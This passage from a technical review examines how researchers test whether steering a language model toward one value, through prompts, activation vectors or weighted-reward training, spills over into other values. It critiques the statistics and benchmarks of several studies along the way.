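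Part of this dominance may come from the questions. In one example, the prompt describes a person who strongly values pleasure, slightly values achievement and power, slightly rejects independence and strongly rejects excitement. The model must again choose whether to give money to charity or spend it on a luxury, and answer in at most 100 words. All six models whose answers the paper prints choose the luxury, mainly for the sake of pleasure. The dilemma has only two options and gives the model little reason to mention excitement, so a weak score for rejecting excitement doesn't prove that the model ignored that part of the profile. An evaluator could test this by adding questions where each of the five values affects the choice.

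The most striking failure was that conformity could fall when a prompt asked for slightly more of it along with strong universalism, a value in mild tension with conformity. This is a requested change going in the wrong direction rather than spillover in the strict sense, because the user asked for conformity to change. An average across the five values could hide the failure.

To find the cause, an evaluator can test the two requests separately and then together. Suppose that asking for slight conformity raises the conformity score by 0.5 points, and asking for strong universalism lowers it by 1.2. If the score falls by 0.7 when both are requested, the effects add up, and the fall is ordinary spillover from universalism that outweighs the weaker request. If it falls by 1.5 instead, combining the requests has lowered it by a further 0.8, which single-value tests would not have predicted.

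Value profiles can still be useful when the aim is to predict people's opinions. Kim and colleagues built profiles for 22 demographic groups from 5% of the OpinionQA data, put them into prompts, and checked how often the models picked a group's most common survey answer. Compared with prompts that only named the group, the profiles raised average accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3 32B and from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4. But while Phi-4 improved from 44.5% to 57.4% on religious groups, it dropped from 60.3% to 57.2% on regional ones.

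### Starting points and one-sided steering

A model that already strongly expresses a trait has little room to express it more. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) presents steerability indices designed to account for this. Its benchmark covers 32 persona dimensions, such as agreeableness, political liberalism and the belief that the ends justify the means. A prompt gives the model one or more principles that fit one end of a dimension, such as "I like pushing people around" for low agreeableness. The model is then asked whether it would make other statements about the same dimension.

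Its yes-or-no answers produce a profile, a distribution that describes how likely it is to give answers in the positive direction. For steering in that direction with k principles, the index is

γ⁺ = [W(p, p⁺) − W(pₖ, p⁺)] / W(p⁺, p⁻)

Here p is the unsteered profile and pₖ is the steered one. The extremes p⁺ and p⁻ are the profiles of models that always answer in the positive or negative direction. W is the Wasserstein distance, which OpinionQA also uses. The index is positive if steering brings the profile closer to the requested extreme and negative if it moves the profile away. The index for the negative direction uses p⁻ as the goal instead.

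In a simplified example where each profile is just the probability of giving an agreeable answer, an unsteered model starts at 80%. Steering toward agreeableness raises this to 90%, so the positive index is (0.2 − 0.1)/1 = 0.1. Steering away from it lowers the probability to 30%, so the negative index is (0.8 − 0.3)/1 = 0.5. The model looks five times as steerable in the negative direction, but most of that difference comes from the starting point. Steering achieved 50% of the possible increase (10 of 20 points) and 63% of the possible decrease (50 of 80 points).

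Miehling and colleagues tested six small models from 2024 or earlier and found that their starting points were skewed and that steering was asymmetric. Phi-3 mini, for instance, was already close to one extreme on openness before any steering. The table shows the average size of the indices for personality traits after a model is given a single principle.

| Model | Positive direction | Negative direction |
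|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Phi-3 medium | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Granite 13B | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Granite 7B | 0.07 | 0.19 |

All six models moved further in the negative direction than in the positive one, but these figures don't show whether they resisted positive steering or had less room to move that way. Dividing each change by the room available would help, although the result becomes unstable when a model starts very close to the limit. Using more principles usually had a larger effect, which levelled off sooner in the more advanced models.

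VALUEFLOW found the opposite for several values, which were easier to raise than to lower. The two studies used different traits, models and types of answer, so they don't necessarily conflict. A model may say "yes" to an unpleasant statement more readily than it would defend one in its own words. Evaluators should therefore be careful about using yes-or-no tests to predict how a model will write.

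The benchmark tests a model only on the dimension it was steered toward, so it doesn't measure spillover. Miehling and colleagues explain that each statement is labeled for only one dimension, which prevents them from studying how a model's traits change jointly. An evaluator could still use the same data to look for spillover, for example by steering a model toward low agreeableness and then asking it the questions about narcissism. Doing this for every pairing of the 32 dimensions would take 32 × 31 = 992 off-target tests in each steering direction.

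The missing labels would make those cells hard to interpret. "I like pushing people around" counts as a statement about agreeableness, but it also suggests a desire for power. If a model prompted with it then expresses more desire for power, it may only be following the prompt. People should therefore rate the principles on the other dimensions before the test, so that the evaluator can choose the ones least related to them.

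## Testing models steered through their activations

When developers steer a model by changing its activations, an evaluator can check for likely spillover before the model generates any text. Each value has its own steering direction, and the evaluator can measure how much two directions overlap. Pan and colleagues use these overlaps to predict which values will change together, and then to combine the directions in a way that should prevent steering toward one value from changing the others.

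### Overlap between steering directions

The inner product of two directions is the sum of the products of their matching entries. When the directions for values A and B both have length 1, their inner product is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. If it is 0.7, adding one unit of A's direction to the activations also moves them 0.7 units along B's direction.

A Gram matrix, G, is a table of all the inner products. This one is for the four climate values on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from 2024.

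| | Accuracy | Technology and economics | Social justice | Future ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Technology and economics | 0.62 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Social justice | 0.54 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Future ethics | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 1 |

The overlaps are large partly because each of these "contrast" directions is the difference in activations between a persona and a neutral prompt. Since every persona takes a stance, unlike the neutral prompt, all four directions include a general shift toward being opinionated. This shared component accounts for about three-quarters of the variation among them.

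If w lists how much of each value the user requests, ordinary steering adds the directions in those amounts, and the movement along each direction is Gw. In the two-value example, a request of (1, 0) gives movements of (1, 0.7). The correction uses the coefficients α = G⁻¹w instead, where G⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix. The movement is then GG⁻¹w = w, which is exactly the request. For A and B, the coefficients are (1.96, −1.37):

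movement along A = 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1

movement along B = 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0

The combined vector adds a large amount of A's direction and subtracts enough of B's to cancel the overlap. It is 1.4 times as long as A's direction alone, so it disturbs the activations more for the same movement along A. With an inner product of 0.87 between the two directions, it would be twice as long as A's direction.

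### The climate test

To see whether the correction changes what the model writes, Pan and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 3B toward each value in turn on 200 climate questions. A judge model compared every steered answer with an unsteered one on all four values, judging each pair three times. The majority verdict counted, and a tie was worth half a win. The target effect is the steered answer's win rate on the requested value. The net steering effect is the target effect minus the average win rate on the other three values.

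| Steering | Requested value | Other values | Net steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | +5.9% |
| Corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | +14.0% |

The increase in the net effect is statistically significant, but it doesn't support Pan and colleagues' claim that uncorrected steering leaks substantially into other values. By their own standard, a win rate of 50% means no change, and the other values averaged 49.4%. Uncorrected steering therefore didn't raise them on average, although increases in some values could have cancelled out decreases in others. The steering was weak and not very specific, since it raised even the requested value only slightly.

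Of the improvement, 1.6 points came from a larger target effect and 6.5 points from lowering the other values. Their average gap from 50% grew from 0.6 points to 7.1, so the correction made spillover worse if spillover means any unrequested change.

This fall doesn't follow from the algebra. A corrected request for A should produce no movement along B, so the win rate should be near 50%. One likely reason for the difference is that answers were limited to 256 tokens (words or word fragments).

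One of the paper's examples shows why this can matter. A tenant asks how to get a landlord to install better insulation, and the model is steered toward accuracy. The uncorrected answer mentions cost savings and a higher property value. The corrected answer tells the tenant to check the attic and measure how well the insulation works. The correction raised a judge's score for accuracy from 3 to 5 out of 5 and lowered the score for technology and economics from 3 to 0. Pan and colleagues count both changes as improvements, but cost savings may be the argument most likely to persuade a landlord.

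The results also vary by value. The figures below count each of the three judge votes separately, so their averages differ slightly from those above.

| Requested value | Uncorrected: requested value | Uncorrected: other values | Corrected: requested value | Corrected: other values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.9% | 50.7% | 64.8% | 49.7% |
| Technology and economics | 51.9% | 49.9% | 53.1% | 40.1% |
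| Social justice | 52.7% | 47.1% | 59.4% | 37.7% |
| Future ethics | 55.0% | 49.2% | 50.9% | 46.3% |

Accuracy comes closest to the correction's intended result, with a larger target effect and almost no average change in the other values. For future ethics, the correction removed most of the target effect. Little of its direction may remain after subtracting the overlap with social justice, although social justice has the same overlap and its target effect increased the most. Pan and colleagues suggest that the social-justice persona produces the most distinctive text, which may make its direction stronger.

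The paper reports only the average of the three other values for each request. It therefore doesn't show whether correcting an answer about nuclear power toward social justice lowered its scores for accuracy, cost or future ethics. The judge scored all of these, so a full table of requested and measured values would need no new experiments.

### Was the corrected push simply stronger?

The inner products above imply that the corrected vector for social justice is more than twice as long as the uncorrected one. Pan and colleagues used the same strength setting, 26, for both methods and don't say whether they shortened the corrected vector to match. If they didn't, the corrected vector pushed the model's activations more than twice as hard as the uncorrected one.

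A smaller test with 20 questions suggests that the correction may help partly because it makes the vector longer. Uncorrected steering at a strength of 45 had a net effect of 11.7%, about the same as corrected steering at 26 (10.4%). This contradicts the paper's argument that extra strength can't help uncorrected steering because it increases the target effect and the leakage in proportion. But a longer vector can't explain everything, because at a strength of 45 the other values won 62.7% of comparisons without the correction and 47.3% with it.

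These win rates aren't comparable with those from the main test. At a strength of 26, corrected steering scored 73.8% on the requested value in the small test and 56.8% in the main one, a difference the paper doesn't explain. A better design would adjust the strengths until both methods have the same effect on the requested value, then compare their effects on the other values. It would also include steering in a random direction, to show how much any disturbance of the same size changes the verdicts.

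### More values and other models

Pan and colleagues repeated the climate test with 8, 10 and 12 values, using 50 questions each time. The condition number in the table measures how entangled a set of directions is. It is 1 when the directions are all at right angles to each other, and 5.7 for two directions with an inner product of 0.7.

| Number of values | Condition number | Uncorrected net effect | Corrected net effect |
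|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.4 | +5.9% | +14.0% |
| 8 | 157.6 | −3.5% | +9.0% |
| 10 | 208.7 | −3.4% | +6.7% |
| 12 | 329.7 | +6.0% | +17.8% |

The correction helped every time. With eight values, uncorrected steering toward accuracy had a net effect of −33.4%, so it raised other values far more than accuracy. The correction brought this to −3.7%, so steering no longer favored other values by much, but it still didn't favor accuracy. For fairness to people alive today, the correction raised the net effect from 6.0% to 36.0%.

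The condition number predicts these results poorly. Both methods did best with 12 values, where the directions overlapped most. In a separate test on medical ethics, the condition number was only 5.3, yet the correction raised the net effect from 2.5% to 14.2%, a larger gain than with the four climate values. If overlap were the main problem, the correction should have helped less there.

Gains on larger models were smaller. On Llama 3.1 8B, the main text reports a rise from 1.0% to 3.4% for contrast directions, while an appendix table gives 1.2% and 4.0%. On Qwen2.5 7B, the net effect rose from 2.5% to 7.2%, as the win rate on the requested value rose from 59.6% to 65.0% and the average for the other values went from 57.1% to 57.8%. So Qwen did show the off-target increases that the correction was meant to remove, and they remained after the correction. This test had only 50 questions, and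 all three models date from 2024.

### Requests for two related values

The main test targeted one value at a time, but activation steering can also mix values in chosen proportions. Pan and colleagues tested five equal mixtures of two or three values. The average net effect was −2.6% without the correction and +1.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Prompts that named the same values reached +6.2%.

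The correction did worst on closely related values. In another test, with equal weight on social justice and future ethics, steering had a net effect of 15.5% without the correction and 3.5% with it. The correction moves each value by exactly the requested amount, but it has to combine large positive and negative coefficients to keep the remaining values at zero. In these tests, it helped when the inner product of the two requested directions was 0.62 or lower and hurt when it was 0.76 or higher.

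Pan and colleagues argue that users who want related values to rise together can give weight to both. This is a sensible way to state in advance which changes to allow, but the correction handles such requests worst. They suggest weakening the correction for these requests but haven't yet tested whether this improves the answers.

### Judges and people

Pan and colleagues had two judge models, DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o, score the same 7,200 comparisons. The judges gave the same verdict 59.2% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.393). Even when neither called a tie, they disagreed on 27% of comparisons. Yet the net effects for the corrected contrast directions were almost identical, at 15.3% and 15.4%, because random disagreements average out over hundreds of comparisons. The net effects differed more for directions taken from classifiers that detect each value, at 1.5% under one judge and 8.1% under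 the other.

Averaging can't remove mistakes that both judges share, so the human study in the appendix is an important check. After excluding one annotator whose labels had almost no relation to anyone else's, Pan and colleagues had human verdicts on 240 comparisons from the main test. These verdicts agreed with the judge's at a kappa of 0.51, while the three people who labelled every item agreed with one another at 0.41.

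| How often people chose the steered answer | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| On the requested value | 14.9% | 32.7% |
| On other values | 11.5% | 13.6% |

These percentages are low because ties count against the steered answer. The correction made steering more specific in people's ratings as well as the judge's. Most of the gain in the judge's ratings came from lowering the other values, whereas in people's ratings it came from raising the requested one.

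Pan and colleagues had said that if the correction successfully suppressed other values, the figure for those values would fall. It was 2 points higher after the correction. With only about 70 comparisons per method, that difference is no evidence of a rise, but the study doesn't confirm the fall in the judge's results. The appendix leaves out how often people preferred the unsteered answer, so readers can't convert these figures into win rates and compare them directly with the judge's.

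### Steering compared with prompting

Instructing the model to emphasize a value worked about as well as corrected steering. On the same 200 questions, the instruction had a net effect of 16.9%, compared with 14.0% for steering, a difference that could be due to chance.

The prompt's wording strongly affected the results. On a subset of 50 questions, three versions of the prompt scored 12.6%, 21.5% and 29.2%, compared with 15.3% for corrected steering. The best version gave the model a persona. The prompts also lowered the other values slightly, to average win rates of 44% to 49%, compared with 42.5% for corrected steering. Part of the difference may come from length, because prompted answers were limited to 200 tokens and steered answers to 256.

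Pan and colleagues then combined a prompt with corrected steering at half strength. On 100 questions, the combination had a net effect of 27.7%, compared with 17.1% for the prompt alone and 12.9% for full-strength steering alone. The answers were about as fluent as with steering alone. But the combination used the plain instruction, the weakest of the three wordings, and the persona prompt alone had scored 29.2% on half of those questions. So steering can add to a weak prompt, but it is still unknown whether it adds anything to a good one.

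### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

A test with four values can miss changes outside those four. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured 67 behaviours on Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. These behaviours, which include concision, empathy and refusing harmful requests, cover a model's conduct more than its values, but the same method would work for values.

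Ong and colleagues built a cross-effect matrix, which shows how steering each behaviour changes every other behaviour. For each behaviour, they made a steering direction from prompts that encourage it and prompts that suppress it. They kept the direction only if it reliably changed that behaviour, which left 47 to 52 directions per model. They also found the widest range of strengths, from negative to positive, at which the text didn't degenerate.

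The model then answered 96 prompts, four times at each of five strengths. The prompts came from six contexts, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, because a behaviour can't change in a context where it can't appear. A judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased, and they averaged the slopes. Multiplying the average slope by the width of the range of strengths gives the total change. If the empathy score rises steadily from 2.0 at the most negative strength to 2.4 at the most positive, the entry for empathy is +0.4.

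The whole procedure takes about 128,000 answers per model. After a correction for the thousands of tests, 33% to 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. This measures the full change from suppressing a behaviour to encouraging it, so doing only one of these would produce roughly half as much. In a small control test, steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength.

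Some steering directions had far more side effects than others. On Gemma 3 4B, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine. The largest single effect came from steering toward clear explanations of policy, which raised initiative by 1.09 points.

One pattern explained about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Models at one end explained more, gave more examples and took more initiative, while those at the other gave short, minimal answers. This pattern resembles the shared "opinionated" component in the climate directions, and it means dozens of side effects may have a single cause. Length accounted for at most 19% of the variation in the effects, so the pattern isn't only a matter of length. It also doesn't explain every side effect, because about half of the significant ones stayed largely the same after the researchers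 removed it.

The scores depend heavily on the judge model. A second judge model ranked a sample of answers in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93), but agreement with a human rater was much weaker. One of the researchers rated answers on 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and their agreement with the judge met the study's threshold on only four.

### Why overlap can't predict every side effect

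On Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs like these.

No symmetric measure of similarity can correctly predict both effects in such a pair. The inner product of A and B is the same as that of B and A, so it gives the same prediction for both effects, and one prediction must be wrong. If 26% of pairs have opposite signs, a symmetric measure could still get 87% of the signs right. But the cosine similarity between directions (the inner product after scaling both to length 1) explained at most 19% of the variance in the effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%, so asymmetry is only part of the problem.

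The Gram matrix is also symmetric, so the correction can backfire on such pairs. In this invented example, the two directions have an inner product of 0.3.

| Steering one unit along | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| A's direction | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| B's direction | −0.3 | +1.0 |

If the user requests A, the correction subtracts some of B's direction, which removes the unwanted rise in B. If the user requests B, the correction uses −0.33 units of A's direction and 1.10 units of B's. It subtracts A's direction to cancel an expected rise in A, but steering toward B already lowers A. A therefore falls by 0.33 + 1.10 × 0.3 = 0.66 points, compared with 0.30 without the correction.

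The inverse matrix guarantees only the movement along the chosen directions in the layer where the developer adds the vector. It can't guarantee what later layers do with that movement, or that each direction captures its value and nothing else. It also doesn't protect values outside the matrix. Suppose a third value's direction is at right angles to A's and has an inner product of 0.5 with B's. If A and B have an inner product of 0.7, as before, steering toward A without the correction doesn't move the activations along the third direction. The correction subtracts 1.37 times B's direction, which moves them by −1.37 × 0.5 = −0.69. Pan and colleagues recommend adding any value worth protecting to the matrix, but a developer can do this only for values they have thought of.

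A correction could use measured effects instead of inner products. In the invented example, steering with 0.28 units of A's direction and 0.92 of B's would raise B by one point and leave A unchanged. Pan and colleagues tried a correction that included estimates of how each value's score responds to steering, but the estimates varied too much between questions to be useful, with a standard deviation about 12 times the average. Ong and colleagues measured much steadier effects by using 20 answers to each prompt and a range of steering strengths, so the idea may be worth trying again.

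### Forecasting side effects

Building a cross-effect matrix is expensive, so Ong and colleagues also tried to predict its entries without steering the model. They used 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model to train two components. One is a set of probes, simple formulas that estimate each behaviour's score from the activations in a later layer. The other is a map, W, which predicts the later layer's activations from those in the layer where steering would take place. If vᵢ is the steering direction for behaviour i and rⱼ is the probe for behaviour j, the forecast is

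predicted effect of i on j = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

The map carries the steering direction forward through the model, and the probe estimates whether the result indicates more or less of behaviour j. The forecast for how steering A affects B uses A's direction and B's probe. The reverse forecast uses B's direction and A's probe, so the two can have different signs.

Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine similarity got 66% to 75% right among the 10% it predicted to be largest, so the method's advantage over it was small and could be chance. The method was better than cosine at ranking the effects of a new steering direction, with average correlations of 0.35 to 0.39 between predicted and measured effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine. All these figures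 exclude behaviours that the probes couldn't recognize reliably.

The forecasts are most useful for deciding what to test first. When the method correctly flagged an effect as one of the largest tenth, it got the sign right at least 90% of the time. But the tenth it predicted would be largest included only 18% to 23% of these effects, so an evaluator who tested only the flagged behaviours would miss about four-fifths of them. How much a behaviour usually changes under steering was a better guide to the size of an effect, but measuring that requires data from other steering directions.

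Forecasts also shouldn't replace direct tests of safety. Some developers check whether a new direction is similar to the one that controls refusals, but a direction that looks unrelated may still change how often the model refuses. On Gemma 3 4B, this similarity had a correlation of only 0.01 to 0.24 with the measured effect on refusals, depending on the version of the test.

### What general side-effect tests miss

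*SteeringSafety* (2025), originally called SteeringControl, is one of several benchmarks that test steered models for broader damage. It uses 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety to compare five steering methods on three model families. Social behaviours deteriorated the most, by up to 76%. Steering refusals often worsened moral judgment, and steering hallucination shifted political views in ways that varied by model. The political shift is a clear case of spillover into values, and it showed up only because the benchmark measured political views during a test about factual errors.

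Yang and colleagues compared 23 steering methods, including prompts and fine-tuning, on up to 500 concepts. They measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, following instructions, resistance to jailbreaks, unnecessary refusals, social bias and truthfulness. No activation method expressed the requested concept more strongly than their main prompting method without a larger average side effect. For most methods with adjustable strength, side effects grew with the target effect. Side effects also tended to be worse in languages other than English. With the smaller model, 11 of 13 methods reduced the relevance of answers more in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish than in English, although they usually expressed the requested concept about as strongly.

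These tests can rule out methods that damage the whole model, but they can't show whether a method changes the balance between values. A model steered toward social justice could stop mentioning the construction costs of nuclear power and still get the same scores.

Even studies of value steering often check for side effects only on general abilities. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) steered four models toward 12 Chinese social values, such as patriotism, freedom and the rule of law. The models faced dilemmas in which one option upheld a value and the other sacrificed it, usually for short-term or personal gain. Across four languages, steering raised support for the target values by an average of 5.87 points out of 100. On Qwen3 8B, scores on general-knowledge tests fell by no more than half a point, which is good evidence that the model kept its knowledge.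 But the study scored each steered model only on the value it was steered toward, so we can't tell whether steering toward patriotism, for example, reduced support for freedom.

Because the other option so often involves personal gain, the 12 directions may also share a general preference for putting society first. If so, steering toward any one value would raise many of the others, and the study would count this as success at steering each one. Xu and colleagues already have 200 test dilemmas for every value. Testing each steered model on the dilemmas for the other 11 values would take 12 × 11 × 200 = 26,400 answers per model and language, and would show how steering toward each value affects the others.

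## Testing models trained on weighted rewards

When developers steer by training on weighted rewards, each weighting of the objectives can produce a different model to test. Most studies plot the models' scores on two objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and judge the training method by the shape of the plot.

### From several rewards to one training signal

The usual method trains the model to maximize the average of

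w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … − β log(π/π₀)

The r's are reward-model scores for an answer, and the w's are objective weights that add up to 1. π is the probability the model gives the answer, and π₀ is that probability before training. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the untrained starting point, and here a larger β makes it stronger. A value without a reward model doesn't appear in the formula. The penalty limits how much the model changes overall, but it doesn't distinguish a loss of accuracy from a harmless change of wording.

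In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) write the weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful," so they don't need a separate training run for each set of weights. They vary the weights during training and calculate the reward for each answer using the weights in its prompt, which teaches the model what the percentages mean.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, adapted DPO to several objectives and called the result MODPO. For two objectives, it takes pairs of answers in which people found one more helpful, and minimizes the loss −log σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and

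z = [βd − (1 − w)m] / w

- w is the weight on helpfulness, which leaves 1 − w for the other objective.
- d is how much training has raised the log-probability of the more helpful answer, minus the same figure for the less helpful one.
- m, the margin, is the other objective's reward for the more helpful answer minus its reward for the less helpful one.
- β is the strength of the penalty, as before.

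Suppose 80% of annotators find answer A more helpful than answer B, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. Training pushes z toward this gap. With β = 0.1 and all the weight on helpfulness, d should reach 13.9, so A becomes much more likely. Now suppose the weights are equal and A scores 2 points lower on harmlessness, so m = −2. The target for d becomes (0.5 × 1.39 − 0.5 × 2)/0.1 = −3.05. Training therefore divides the odds of A over B by about 21, even though most annotators found A more helpful.

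In theory, MODPO reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. Zhou and colleagues report that it needs about a third as much computation.

### Conflict and interference

Two objectives conflict if no model could do better on one without doing worse on the other. Training can also damage an objective without such a conflict, because the reward ignored it. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example with Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023. The paper's method, GAPO, trains on both objectives.

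| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Both objectives, with GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 |

Training on helpfulness alone made the model far more harmful, and training on harmlessness alone made it far less helpful. GAPO improved both scores, so the model didn't have to become more harmful to become more helpful. Some real conflict may remain, because GAPO scored 2 points below the helpfulness-only model and 5 points below the harmlessness-only model. An evaluator who finds that steering toward one value has damaged another should check whether another training method avoids the damage before calling it unavoidable.

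### Pareto fronts and hypervolume

One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of results that no other result dominates. Suppose a developer trains three models with different reward weights, and they score (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9) on helpfulness and harmlessness. All three are on the front because switching between any two raises one score and lowers the other.

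Hypervolume is the area of scores that the front dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. From (0, 0), each model covers a rectangle, and any overlap counts only once. The front reaches a harmlessness of 0.9 for helpfulness up to 0.2, then 0.6 up to 0.6, then 0.2 up to 0.9:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48

A single fixed model at (0.8, 0.8) has a higher hypervolume, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even though it can't be steered. This ranking is reasonable, because only users who put more than 86% of their weight on one objective would be better off with the three steered models. But hypervolume, like a summed score, mixes answer quality with the model's response to steering.

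The comparison also depends on the reference point. Measured from (−1, −1), the three models cover 3.28 and the fixed model covers 3.24, so the order reverses. Lee and colleagues place the reference point slightly below the worst scores of any method they tested, so adding a method with even lower scores would change every method's hypervolume. Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

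Weighted sums can miss part of the front. If the middle model scored (0.5, 0.5), it would still be on the front, but no set of weights would select it, because one of the extreme models always has a weighted score of at least 0.55. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, argue that this makes weighted sums unsuitable when the front curves inward. A model that gave each kind of extreme answer half the time would fill the gap on average, scoring (0.55, 0.55). On a plot of averages, it would look the same as a model that gives balanced answers, even though no user would receive a balanced answer from it.

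### Span and reversals

Two checks show whether the weights have any effect. Span is the difference between a model's highest and lowest scores on an objective as the weights vary. A reversal occurs when an objective's score moves in the opposite direction to its weight. The table shows both for the invented models and for a faulty version that gives the harmless answers when the user asks for helpful ones and vice versa. Three settings have two steps between them, so there are four score changes to check for reversals across the two objectives.

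| Model | Hypervolume | Span on each objective | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered correctly | 0.48 | 0.7 | 0 of 4 |
| Steered backwards | 0.48 | 0.7 | 4 of 4 |
| Fixed | 0.64 | 0 | 0 of 4 |

Only the correctly steered model has both a large span and no reversals. Random error can cause small reversals, so the evaluator should report their number, size and margin of error.

Some published measures resemble these checks. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses maximum spread, which combines the spans on all the objectives into one number. It also uses preference compliance, the average cosine similarity between the weights and the scores, and reports that this stayed above 0.9 for its method. But a fixed model with equal positive scores on both objectives would get 0.90 on the six sets of weights tested, so the method's maximum spread of 1.4, compared with 0.6 for a rival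 method, is better evidence that the models responded to the weights.

Lee and colleagues measure the gap between the best-served and worst-served weights, where a smaller gap is better. A fixed model at (0.8, 0.8) would have a gap of 0. They acknowledge that a model can score well by ignoring the weights.

### Predicting conflict before training

A short span isn't always a fault, because some objectives involve little trade-off. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested whether developers can identify these objectives in advance of training with MODPO. They paired helpfulness with seven other objectives from the datasets HelpSteer, which people scored, and UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored. For verbosity, they trained some models to write more and others to write less.

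They measured a conflict rate and a correlation. The conflict rate is the share of answer pairs in the training data for which the two objectives favour different answers. To get the correlation, they had a reference model answer 400 prompts, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored each answer on both objectives. The reference model had learned to imitate good answers but hadn't yet received any preference training. ArmoRM also scored the trained models' answers to the same prompts.

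| Objective paired with helpfulness | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 0.981 | 0.027 | all 5 |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 0.911 | 0.067 | all 5 |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 0.095 | 0.202 | 2 of 5 |
| HelpSteer: more verbosity | −0.162 | 0.226 | 1 of 6 |
| HelpSteer: less verbosity | 0.162 | 0.774 | none |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 0.854 | 0.181 | none |
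| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 0.879 | 0.164 | none |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 0.810 | 0.192 | none |

On HelpSteer, the measurements predicted the outcome well. With a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness and 0.9 on correctness, helpfulness rose from 0.621 to 0.702 and correctness from 0.636 to 0.706. The count of improvements seems to leave out small ones, since average helpfulness in the complexity models exceeded the reference at all five weights.

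Checking for reversals catches a problem that the count misses. In the correctness models, helpfulness fell at every step, from 0.702 to 0.668, as its weight rose from 0.1 to 0.8. All these models beat the reference, but a user who asked for more helpfulness would have got less. This supports Tsoi and Dönmez's advice to train one good model for such pairs instead of offering a choice of weights.

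The models trained to write less were much more steerable. As the weight on helpfulness rose from 0.1 to 0.8, helpfulness increased from 0.573 to 0.696 and verbosity from 0.282 to 0.520. At 0.9, helpfulness fell slightly to 0.690, the only reversal in the series.

### How repetition created apparent conflict

Based on the measurements, both objectives should have improved on UltraFeedback, but the second objective fell below the reference at every weight. In the honesty and instruction-following models, helpfulness fell too. This is odd for a trade-off, where a loss on one objective should bring a gain on the other.

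The answers had become long and repetitive. With a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, the honesty model's answers averaged 897 words, compared with 234 for the reference, and about 97% of the honesty model's answers repeated a four-word sequence. Tsoi and Dönmez had used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word and can trap a model in a loop.

They then generated the answers again from the same models, with a penalty on repetition and a ban on repeating any four-word sequence. On HelpSteer, the answers became about half as long, but the average scores changed by less than 0.01. On UltraFeedback, average helpfulness rose by 0.137 and the second objective by 0.125. The table gives the second objective's scores, with the range across weights for the trained models.

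| Second objective | Reference, greedy | Trained, greedy | Reference, re-decoded | Trained, re-decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.532 | 0.392–0.424 | 0.535 | 0.548–0.553 |
| Instruction-following | 0.515 | 0.395–0.437 | 0.504 | 0.536–0.549 |
| Truthfulness | 0.602 | 0.419–0.507 | 0.595 | 0.543–0.574 |

After re-decoding, helpfulness was also well above the reference in every model, so the apparent conflict with honesty and instruction-following disappeared. Truthfulness was still below the reference at every weight. This could be a real conflict or an effect of repetition, because 23% to 35% of these answers still repeated a four-word sequence, compared with 8% for the reference.

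Re-decoding changed the content of the answers as well as their length, and the same reward model scored both versions. So the experiment can't show whether the new answers were better or whether ArmoRM only penalizes repetition. People or an unrelated judge would have to compare the two versions.

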